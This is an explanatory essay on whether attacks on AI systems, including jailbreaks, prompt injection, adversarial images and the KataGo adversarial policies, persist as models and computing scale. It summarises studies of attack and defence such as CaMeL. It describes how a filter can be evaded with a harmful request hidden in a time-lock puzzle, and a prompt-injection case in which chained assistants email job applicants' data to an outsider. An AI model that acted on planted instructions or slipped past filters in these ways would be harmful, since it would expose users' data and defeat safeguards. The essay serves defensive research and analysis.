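Attack costs may not follow a power law. One published definition treats the balance between attack and defence as a fixed ratio of spending. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out that this definition tacitly assumes the balance stays the same when both sides increase their spending by the same proportion. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the definition implies that $6 million would be just enough against $2 million.

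Their model of the hunt for software flaws shows how that can fail. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender independently finds and fixes *D* of them. On average the attacker is left with

*A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

flaws that still work. Say there are ten flaws. If each side finds two, the attacker has 1.6 usable flaws on average. If both sides double their effort and find four, the attacker has 2.4, so growth has helped the attacker. If both double it again and find eight, the attacker is back to 1.6, and if both find all ten, the attacker has nothing. At low levels of effort the two sides mostly find different flaws, but eventually the defender covers almost everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a large enough army can defend the whole of a border and leave no gaps.

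This result is hopeful for defenders, but it depends on the number of flaws being limited and no new ones appearing. Language models may not meet either condition. The number of possible prompts is astronomically large, and each round of training can open holes as well as close them. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 2.72% on Fable 5. The rate was 8.19% on the update that followed, Fable 5.1, partly because that model refused less often in general.

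### What "persist" can mean

When people say that attacks persist, they may mean that a working attack exists, that an attacker has the resources to find one, or that most attempts succeed. A model could improve on any of these without improving much on the others.

Whether an attack exists is a question about the worst case, and the answer doesn't depend on the attacker's budget. Scaling would end the problem in this sense only if it removed every prompt that makes a model misbehave, including those nobody could find in practice. The two-exponent model is about whether attackers can afford to find an attack, which is normally what matters in security. A bank's safe, for example, only has to cost more to open than a thief can spend.

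*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) shows how far the measures can diverge. It tested Qwen 2.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with half a billion, three billion and seven billion parameters. The larger models took up to 20 times as much computing to break with an attack that uses a model's internal numbers, and up to 2.8 times as much with another attack. Yet the attack success rate was about the same at every size. Depending on which measure is used, scale appears to have achieved either nothing or a great deal. Part of the extra computing was needed only because larger models take more computing to run, not because attacks had become harder to find, but the attacker still has to supply all of it.

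Most attempts on leading models such as Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 now fail, although about a year earlier most attacks tailored to the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded. Which measure a developer should care about depends on the harm. If a chatbot can be rude, the success rate matters, because cutting insults to a thousandth of their number nearly eliminates the problem. If it can help someone make a biological weapon, even one success that an attacker can afford may be too many, and a low success rate is reassuring only if it makes attacks too expensive.

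Under all three meanings, the weak conclusion holds and the strong one fails. The weak one holds because an adaptive attacker can exist whether or not there is progress. Some examples show why the strong one fails.

### Small changes to a picture

In the classic image attack, researchers define the problem with a limit on how far the attacker may change each pixel, and that limit doesn't loosen as attackers get cleverer. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) relies on this fixed limit in its version of adversarial training, which minimises the classifier's error on the worst allowed change. If that error fell to almost nothing, the classifier would be perfectly robust to every attack within the limit.

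No attacker could beat such a classifier, however much computing they had, because there would be no mistakes to find. We also have reason to think that the right answers exist. A photograph of a cat that has been changed too slightly for people to notice is still a photograph of a cat, and people label it correctly without special training. So the strong conclusion is false for this problem, and attackers keep winning because nobody has managed to build the classifier.

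An attacker facing the perfect classifier could switch to another kind of attack, perhaps putting a sticker on a road sign instead of adjusting pixels. Adversarial examples in the broad sense might therefore persist after small pixel changes stop working. But the new attack would involve a different set of inputs, which might also have a perfect defence. The argument holds only if attackers never run out of new kinds of attack in which they initially have the advantage.

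### An attacker who stands still

If the attacker's budget stays fixed, *b* is zero, and any steady rise in the resources an attack requires will eventually exceed that budget. The same experiments that showed stronger models are better attackers also suggest this can happen. Panfilov and colleagues found that success fell sharply once a target became more capable than its attacker. Success depended on the gap between the two, so an attacker who improved as fast as the target would keep about the same chance of success, while one who didn't improve would lose it.

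They forecast from this that people who write jailbreaks by hand should become steadily less effective, because human ability doesn't grow with each new model. The forecast is uncertain because it uses a test score to stand in for a person's skill at manipulation, and the attacking models in the experiments all scored well below the people whose success it predicts. Each attack also had at most 25 tries. Four early Llama models from Meta were much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training, so capability isn't the only thing that protects a target.

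Human attackers have kept up so far. In the 2026 competition on prompt injection, human entrants got past every model at least some of the time. A person can also always use an AI model to help, in which case their budget is no longer fixed.

### A bad player who beats KataGo

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself. To choose a move, it combines a neural network's output with a search through possible continuations. People measure the search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines.

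Go ought to suit the defender, because an attacker can only place a stone or pass, and nobody disagrees about who has won. KataGo had also trained against itself, an opponent that improved exactly as fast as it did. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) chose KataGo for *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could give KataGo's network any position and see the output, but could not see its parameters. Training the first version took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did no search, by getting KataGo to pass when ending the game meant losing. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

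The researchers then trained another adversary, using less than 14% of KataGo's training compute. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures it. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

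The adversary is a very weak Go player, and human amateurs beat it. But a Go expert on the team learned its strategy from game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

Self-play had produced the flaw in KataGo and kept it there with no outside attacker involved, which does not look like an attacker keeping pace with a defender. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had used these weaknesses before. KataGo's enormous skill at ordinary Go had done little to remove the flaw.

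The result also limits what we can conclude from the jailbreak experiments, in which attackers did badly against more capable targets. Those attackers were general-purpose models that applied ready-made methods for a few rounds. The Go adversary had far less general skill than its target, but it had trained only against that opponent. A target with greater general ability than its attacker may still have little protection if the attacker specialises in beating it.

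### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include games that started with such a ring already on the board. These made up only 0.08% of training games, but by May 2023 they had worked well against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games in one test. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, adding about 50% to its training compute, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It still used a ring, but in a slightly different way.

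Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed the repairs for another year and tried two of their own. They put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and repair, training a new attacker each time, and separately built a new Go program on a different type of neural network. The table gives results from both papers, and the lower December 2023 figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's own summary of the work. Each win rate is for an attacker trained against the repaired program, or against the original in the first row.

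| Defender | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before repairs | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, with ring positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more of the same | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
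| New program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows don't show a clear trend, since the attackers had different amounts of training. But every repaired program lost a large share of its games to some new attacker, usually one trained with much less computing than the defender. The attacker that beat the nine-round version 42% of the time was trained with 26% as much computing as that version.

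Old attacks, on the other hand, were easy to stop. In the nine-round experiment, each repaired version quickly learned to beat the previous attacker more than 95% of the time. The final version beat all eight earlier attackers, but its resistance to their eight kinds of ring didn't carry over to a ninth. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so defenders might do well if someone invented a way to find many different attacks at once with less computing.

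The repairs also increased the computing needed for new attacks. Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh attacker that had never seen the intermediate versions. With under 5% of the defender's computing, it won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits, but only 4% when the defender used 4,096. Another attacker used a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, and did worse when KataGo searched more. A working attack still existed after every repair, but some attacks no longer won most games against a defender that searched for long enough. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of computing.

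KataGo kept failing at something that people can easily explain to a novice. In the forum discussion *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer was at first more than 70% confident that the flaw came from the type of network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring patches, combined with a shortage of examples. The new program tested the first cause, because its network can relate distant parts of the board directly, but it still lost to the ring. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against the new program, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

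The shortage of examples is therefore the likelier cause. In a later comment on *Beyond the Board*, the developer explained that rings rarely come up when KataGo plays itself, and that they vary enormously in size, in what is inside them, in which other groups they are racing to capture, and so on. What the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough, so it has many separate flaws, and any one attacker finds one or two before it stops searching.

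So the attack kept working after each repair because the attacker adapted and because KataGo's way of learning never taught it to handle rings in general. The first repair would have stopped an attacker that couldn't adapt. But if KataGo had handled rings as well as an amateur does, no attacker could have won with one, however much it retrained.

### How well the argument fits each problem

The argument fits adversarial images worst, at least in their classic form. The attacker's options are fixed, people can classify the images correctly, and methods that were already well known broke many defences. The attackers adapted, but they didn't have to improve much. More than a decade of failure here looks like the Go case, in which a network performs extremely well on average without learning the general idea that would protect it. This explanation is more worrying than an arms race, because developers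 also hope that a model will learn a general idea when they train its goals.

Prompt injection fits better. As assistants gain access to people's email and money, attacks become more profitable, so attackers' budgets should grow with the models' abilities. Still, the correct behaviour is fairly easy to state. The assistant should do what the user asked and treat everything else as information. For some tasks, developers can also limit the attacker's options by making the assistant choose its actions before it reads any untrusted text. This doesn't work when, for example, a user asks the assistant to read an email and follow the instructions in it, because the model then has to judge which instructions to follow.

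Jailbreaks fit the definition best. Users need to be able to type almost anything, so developers can't limit the possible inputs without making the product much less useful. Attackers see the model's replies and can revise their prompts at once, often with another model's help. People don't fully agree on what the right response is, and Gleave thinks that some jailbreaks work because the training signal never captured what people wanted. But even for jailbreaks, the definition doesn't imply that the problem will last, because a developer could end them with a model that refused every request. The lasting difficulty has been refusing the right requests, and we have to measure how quickly that difficulty grows or shrinks with scale.

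## Proofs that attacks exist and contests that defenders have won

Several theorems bear on whether a language model could ever be completely safe from attack. People often claim these theorems prove more than they do. Defenders have also won some contests, sometimes against attackers who knew exactly how the defence worked.

### The bad writer in the mixture

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that a model learns from text by many kinds of writer. They treat the model as a blend of an ill-behaved writer and a well-behaved one:

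*P* = *α* *P*₋ + (1 − *α*) *P*₊

*P* is the probability the model gives to a piece of text, *P*₋ and *P*₊ are the probabilities under the ill-behaved and well-behaved writers, and *α* is the ill-behaved writer's share before anyone types a prompt. Safety training makes *α* small. Each sentence has a score for some trait, such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).

The theorem needs *α* to be above zero, and it needs two further assumptions. Whatever text comes first, the ill-behaved writer's average score must be no higher than some negative number *γ*. The two writers must also stay distinguishable. Each new sentence from the ill-behaved writer has to be more probable under that writer than under the other, by a factor whose natural logarithm averages more than *β*. Given all this, for any small number *ε* there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below *γ* +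 *ε*, and it needs no more than this many sentences:

(log(1/*α*) + log(1/*ε*) + log 4) ÷ *β*

The prompt works by raising the probability the model assigns to the text coming from the ill-behaved writer. Suppose *α* is one in a billion and *β* is 10. A typical sentence from that writer then multiplies the odds in the writer's favour by about 22,000. The odds are about one to two after two such sentences and more than ten thousand to one after three. The model then continues the text much as the ill-behaved writer would.

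So the prompt's length grows only with the logarithm of how rare the bad behaviour is. If the developer made the ill-behaved writer another thousand times rarer, the attacker would need less than one extra sentence, whereas someone guessing at random would need a thousand times as many attempts.

Some safeguards force the attacker to write a longer prompt but don't make the attack impossible. If the developer has the model draft *n* replies and picks the best-behaved one, the attacker needs only log *n* ÷ *β* more sentences. Refusals during a conversation help the defender more, because each one adds text in the well-behaved style.

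An attacker can't take sentences directly from the ill-behaved part of a model, so Wolf and colleagues trained a second copy of Llama 2 13B chat, an early Meta model, to misbehave and used its sentences to prompt the original. A few sentences were enough to make the original misbehave, roughly as the formula predicts. They also estimated that safety training made *β* about five times larger. From this they conjecture that the training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger.

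The theorem guarantees only that a long enough prompt can make the model about as bad as its ill-behaved part. Suppose that part is insulting in 60% of its sentences, which score −1, and polite in the others, which score +1. Its average is −0.2, so the theorem guarantees a prompt that makes the model insulting about 60% of the time. It guarantees near-certain misbehaviour only if the ill-behaved part misbehaves nearly always. People sometimes take the theorem to mean that a long enough prompt can make any possible behaviour almost certain, and Wolf and colleagues rather encourage this by referring in their abstract to any behaviour with a finite probability.

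A behaviour can also have a positive probability without belonging to any such part. For example, a model might swear in one sentence per million, at random, whatever the text before it. No prompt would make this model swear more, because it contains no persistently foul-mouthed writer for a prompt to bring out. Real models probably do contain something like the ill-behaved writer, given how often role-play works as a jailbreak, but this is an assumption that the theorem doesn't prove. The formula also has no term for model size, and scale could move *α* and *β* in either direction.

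### A filter weaker than its model

Developers often add a filter to a model, usually a smaller program that reads each prompt and blocks dangerous ones. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no such filter can work if it runs much faster than the model. The proof relies on a standard but unproven assumption from cryptography, that time-lock puzzles exist.

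A time-lock puzzle is a calculation that someone can set quickly but nobody else can solve quickly. In the usual example, the solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, the product of two secret prime numbers. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes must do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. Whoever chose the primes can take a shortcut. With *n* = 77 and a starting number of 2, ten squarings amount to raising 2 to the power 1,024. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by 6 × 10, which is 4, and get the answer, 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle *n* has hundreds of digits, and the person setting it can demand as many squarings as they like.

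In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle, recover the request and obey it, but the filter doesn't. Without the solution, the filter can't distinguish this prompt from ordinary ones, so it has to let the prompt through or block ordinary users too.

Ball and colleagues designed the model in the proof for this purpose, and they accept that its behaviour may be contrived. Ordinary chatbots aren't built to look for hidden puzzles and obey what they find inside. The theorem therefore rules out a recipe for filters that works on every possible model, but a good filter may still exist for a particular one. Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that safety can't come from filters outside the model. They point out that contrived flaws in cryptography have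 often come before real ones, and cite a 2016 theft of over $60 million from programs on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, through a flaw that people had considered a theoretical oddity. That is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't show that filters for existing models must fail.

A milder version of the problem could well affect real systems. A filter has to use less compute than the model it protects, which usually makes it less capable. The model may then be able to process requests that the filter can't, such as those in a rare language. This gap in capability widens if the model grows and the filter doesn't.

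A second theorem shows that filters that read the model's answers can fail even when they are more powerful than the model. This result holds only because the proof defines harm so that recognising it requires solving a puzzle that takes impractically long. That definition fits a business plan whose consequences nobody can foresee better than it fits a recipe for poison, which an expert would recognise.

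### Why size can help

Another theorem gives a reason to expect larger networks to be harder to fool. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how many parameters a network needs to fit its training data *smoothly*. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant *L*, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. If *L* is large, an invisible change to a picture may be enough to change the label. For *n* training examples, each described by *d* numbers, a network with *p* parameters must have

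*L* ≥ roughly √(*nd* ÷ *p*)

A network can memorise the examples with about *n* parameters, but then *L* is at least about √*d*, which is 100 if *d* is 10,000. To get *L* down to about 1, the network needs around *nd* parameters, which is 10,000 times as many in this example.

The proof relies on the fact that when data have many dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. The chance that any one such function fits *n* partly random labels is therefore tiny, at most about *e* to the power −*nd*/*L*². A network with *p* parameters can represent very roughly *e*ᵖ meaningfully different functions. For even one of them to be likely to fit, *p* must be at least about *nd*/*L*². Rearranging this gives the formula.

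Bubeck and Sellke then estimated that a robust network for ImageNet, a standard collection of about 14 million photographs, would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks that people had trained for robustness had between 100 million and a billion. Bubeck and Sellke call their estimate highly speculative. It depends heavily on *d*, which nobody knows how to measure. Using the number of pixels would make *d* too high, since real photographs vary in far fewer ways than random pixels could.

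If the estimate is right, adversarial images have lasted partly because networks were too small, and larger ones could help end them. Larger networks would be necessary but not sufficient. Bubeck and Sellke show that a smooth function with about *nd* parameters exists for typical data of the kind they study, but not that training would find it or that it would label new pictures correctly. The necessary size may also be smaller. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops their assumption about how the data are spread out and concludes that a number of parameters proportional to *n* may be enough.

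### Attacks that exist but nobody can find

Every password-protected account will let a stranger in if they enter the correct password. If the password is 12 random characters from the 94 on a keyboard, there are about 5 × 10²³ possibilities. A thief who could try a trillion a second would need about 15,000 years to try them all, and the time this search takes is what protects the account. By the worst-case measure, which leaves out search time, the account is no safer than one that accepts any password, because in both cases some input lets the thief in.

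A proof that an attack exists doesn't show that anyone can carry it out. That depends on how many inputs work and how much an attacker learns from a failed attempt. A login page accepts only one password for an account, and it gives the same reply whether one character is wrong or all twelve are. A chatbot may fail on a great many prompts, and an attacker can learn more from its replies.

Wolf and colleagues did somewhat more than prove that attacks exist. They made a badly behaved copy of the model they were attacking, and sentences from that copy worked as an attack. But an outsider can't make such a copy if the model's parameters are secret.

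A hard search protects a password from an attacker, but it can also work against the defender. In the proof by Ball and colleagues, the attacker sets a puzzle that the filter has to solve.

### A game with nothing left to find

A program can play noughts and crosses, or tic-tac-toe, perfectly using a method called minimax. It scores each finished game as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, then works backwards. Each earlier position gets the highest value among the positions one move later if it is the program's turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's. The empty board has a value of 0, so a program that always makes the highest-valued move never loses.

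Studying the program doesn't help an opponent, because the calculation already covers every reply. The calculation is feasible because there are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares. In principle minimax would work for Go too, but Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, so KataGo has to estimate their values with a neural network. Attackers beat it by steering the game into positions where the estimates were wrong.

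### Adding bits to a key

Cryptographers can't list every possible attack either, but they can make one kind require an enormous amount of computing. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, a string of 0s and 1s called bits. A key of *k* bits has 2ᵏ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of an attacker who tries them all but hardly changes the user's work. If computers become a thousand times faster, ten more bits cancel the attacker's gain, and the user still keeps most of the benefit of the faster computer. Growth in computing therefore favours the defender, provided the attacker has no better method than trying keys.

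The Data Encryption Standard (DES) shows that a cipher gets cheaper to break if its key doesn't grow. The US government adopted the IBM-designed cipher in 1977. Its 56-bit key had about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible values. That same year, the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman objected that a machine costing about $20 million could find a key in roughly a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in 56 hours.

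The rest of DES's design lasted better than its key. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, but it did surprisingly little damage to DES. It later emerged that IBM's designers had known about the method since 1974 and had prepared for it.

In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals to replace DES. Cryptographers around the world attacked the fifteen candidates for about two years, and in 2000 NIST chose a design by Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. The shortest AES key has 128 bits. A machine that could try every DES key in one second would need about 150 trillion years to try every 128-bit key. Doubling the key length to 256 bits multiplies the number of keys by about 3 × 10³⁸, while encryption takes about 40% more work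 because the number of scrambling rounds rises from 10 to 14.

Nobody has proved that AES has no serious shortcut. The evidence against one is that many capable people have looked, and a 2011 attack on the full cipher is only about four times faster than trying every key. The success of AES partly reflects selection, because cryptographers have broken many other ciphers and kept the designs that survived.

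### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

Longer keys protect well against faster computers but may not protect against better mathematics, and AI progress can supply both. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found in July with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other improved on earlier attacks against a shortened version of AES. That version had seven rounds, while the full AES-128 has ten, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Neither attack affected a system in use.

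Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026), thought the timing of AI attacks on cryptography could hardly be better, because governments and companies are choosing new algorithms anyway. He expected the algorithms that survive these attacks to deserve more trust, unless AI undermines all of cryptography's hard problems at once.

In a more serious case, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026 that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and, according to the companies, "have always existed". The attacks were therefore possible before AI made them easier to discover.

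The companies have not named the algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell how much easier an attack has become. They see no immediate threat to the public. They report that the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer algorithms that rely on different mathematics. Those standards replace older public-key systems, which let strangers agree on a key or check a signature, so the weaknesses are presumably in those older systems and not in ciphers such as AES. Both companies plan to finish switching their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they intended.

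The US government was already pressing for the same switch. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* covers a National Security Agency advisory of 2 December and a statement in which three US agencies found no "immediate and widespread threat" from recent AI advances. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed a theoretical attack by quantum computer on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Experts cited in MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* say it falls far short of breaking either standard as used today. The weaknesses in the joint statement are unrelated to that attack.

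Defenders in cryptography have done well, but their success was not inevitable. When an algorithm is broken, they can usually switch to one based on different mathematics. Switching doesn't protect messages that a spy has already recorded, because those copies are still encrypted with the old algorithm.

### Pictures with a guarantee

Some image classifiers now come with a mathematical guarantee, or certificate, that no change below a certain size will alter the label of a given picture. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain the cheapest way to get one. The designer builds the network from layers that can't magnify differences between inputs, so that its Lipschitz constant *L* is known in advance. Then

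safe distance = margin ÷ (*L* × √2)

where the margin is the gap between the network's highest score and the next highest. If *L* is 1 and the margin is 0.5, the label can't change until the picture has moved a distance of about 0.35. Every attack within that distance fails, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report some of the best results so far. CIFAR-10 contains very small photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet is the much harder collection that Bubeck and Sellke considered. The last column gives the share of pictures that the network labels correctly with a guarantee at the stated distance.

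| Pictures | Parameters | Distance | Correct without attack | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

These distances are small. At a distance of 36/255, an attacker could change one colour value in one pixel by 36 of its 255 brightness steps, or change every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by less than one step. Networks with the guarantee are also less accurate than ordinary networks, which label well over 80% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

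Scale does help here, but only with enough training data. On a version of ImageNet with 400 categories, Hu and colleagues raised the certified share at distance 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% by making the network four times as wide. On CIFAR-10, a larger network did slightly worse than a smaller one at the longer distances until they added computer-generated training images.

A certificate proves that a label is stable, but the label can still be wrong. If the network confidently labels a picture of a cat as guacamole, the certificate guarantees that it will give the same label to every picture close enough to that one. The method also doesn't extend easily to language models. These rely on attention, a type of layer that relates each word to the others, and standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the type of network built around attention,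 with certificates at comparable distances. It is also unclear what counts as a small change to a prompt, since adding the word "not" can reverse its meaning.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates instructions from information, which otherwise reach a model in one stream of text. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to divide the work between two language models.

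Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the notes of a meeting and email a summary to a colleague. The first model sees the request but never the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has the second model summarise them and emails the result to the colleague. The second model reads the notes and writes the summary, but has no tools. If someone has hidden an instruction in the notes to forward the user's emails to a stranger, only the second model reads it, and that model can't send email.

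The attacker might still corrupt the information itself. If the user had asked the assistant to write to whatever address the notes gave, the attacker could change the address. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL therefore labels every piece of information with its source and who may read it. Before each action, ordinary software checks the labels against fixed rules.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested the design with five language models in systems where one assistant delegates work to others. Without CaMeL, prompt injections succeeded 12.9% of the time on average, compared with 0.2% when each assistant used CaMeL separately. The low rate is weak evidence by itself, because the attacks were static and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no defence. The design is better evidence, because it keeps the attacker's text from ever reaching the model that makes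 the plan.

The few attacks that succeeded got through where one assistant handed work to another. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The first two assistants treated the instruction as data, but the coordinating assistant pasted the summary into its request to the assistant that sends messages. That assistant took the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any such system with more than one assistant and a source of untrusted text has this weakness. They removed it by giving the assistants separate channels for instructions and data, after which no attack in the test succeeded.

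Guarantees like this depend on applying the design in full. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's main principle to check each command that an assistant runs on a computer, and found no clear drop in successful attacks, though this result applies only to that adaptation. Designers also deliberately weaken the guarantees by relaxing the rules to keep systems usable. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that this is common in systems of this type and that reviewers should look hardest at those exceptions.

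CaMeL's main drawback is that it makes assistants less useful. On a set of 112 harmless professional tasks, it reduced the share that assistants completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. More capable models seem to be better at planning without seeing the data, so the loss shrinks as models improve. But some tasks don't fit the design at all, because the right plan depends on what the assistant reads. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that some defences leave an assistant unable to do such tasks. In a summary quoted by Willison, the researchers who proposed a related set of designs acknowledge that they constrain assistants "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks".

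### What open-ended tasks lack

In noughts and crosses, cryptography and certified images, the defender can define failure exactly, for example as a lost game or a message opened with a stolen key. But whether a chatbot's answer is harmful is often a matter of judgement, and it may depend on who is asking, since a toxicologist and a poisoner can type the same question.

A cipher keeps out thieves because only its owner has the key. CaMeL can similarly distinguish the user from a web page because their words arrive by different routes. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, so the attacker's words arrive by the trusted route and no key distinguishes the attacker from other users. Separating instructions from data can therefore greatly reduce prompt injection but does almost nothing to stop jailbreaks. A developer could check users' identities and give toxicologists more access, but most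 people who ask a chatbot about poisons mean no harm and have no credentials to show.

Adding ten bits to a cipher's key makes almost no extra work for the user and multiplies the attacker's search by about a thousand. Nobody has found a change to a language model that takes the developer so little effort and reliably multiplies the attacker's work. In the formula of Wolf and colleagues, if the developer makes bad behaviour a thousand times rarer, the attacker can compensate by adding a sentence to the prompt. Real models may not follow this formula, though, and the length of a prompt doesn't measure how hard it is to find.

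Developers can sometimes get these advantages by narrowing the task. Suppose a bank's assistant can only report balances and move money between a customer's own accounts, and ordinary software enforces those limits. An attacker who took complete control of the model still couldn't send the money to a stranger. But the assistant also couldn't read a builder's email and pay the attached bill for the customer.

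## What growth in models and computing has done to attack and defence

A new chatbot is usually larger than the one it replaces. It has also had more safety training and has better filters, and the people attacking it have better tools. If fewer attacks succeed, we can't tell why just by comparing the two chatbots. Researchers can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time in small models whose parameters are public. Tests of commercial models are less controlled, but they cover the systems people use.

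### Size on its own

Howe and colleagues ran the fullest experiment of this kind, presented at ICML in 2025. They tested language models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. In six classification tasks, the model had to decide whether an email is spam, whether a film review is favourable, which of two answers is more helpful, which of two answers is less harmful, whether two passwords match, or which of two words is longer. In a seventh task it had to refuse harmful requests. Classification makes it clear whether an attack succeeded. The researchers counted only examples that the model got right before the attack, so that they wouldn't count ordinary mistakes as successful attacks.

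All three attacks add a short string of text to the input. One chooses the string at random, another uses gradients to choose it, and the third builds it piece by piece, keeping the versions that do the most damage.

Larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on word length, size made no difference. The Qwen results were just as mixed. Larger models were consistently better at refusing harmful requests, but only the models in that task had already had safety training. Howe and colleagues think the larger ones had benefited more from that training.

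Size can also make a model easier to attack. Howe and colleagues mention attacks that fill a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour, which often work better on larger models that can read more text at once.

### Training against attacks

Adversarial training made a much bigger difference. Each round added 200 new attacks to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, and more rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

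On the spam task, adversarial training cut the success rate of attacks of a given strength from 50% to less than 10%. It used only a hundred-thousandth as much computing as the model's original training.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of resistance, but each round and the training as a whole took more computing. They kept any advantage they started with but did not widen it. They were better at resisting attacks that differed slightly from those in training. The models had trained on attacks with the string at the end of the input. When the string was moved to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model did well when the string came at the beginning. General ability seems to help a model extend what it has learned, but only slightly. KataGo responded to new versions of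 an old trick in the same way.

### When both sides double their computing

Howe and colleagues then measured how much more computing an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate when the developer does more adversarial training. They plotted the two amounts on logarithmic axes, where a slope of 1 would mean that the attacker has to double its computing whenever the developer does. The slope was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker gains an advantage if both sides double their computing.

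A small difference in slope compounds as computing grows. If the slope were 0.7, a figure chosen only for illustration, ten doublings of the developer's computing would multiply it by 1,024 but multiply the computing the attacker needs by only 128.

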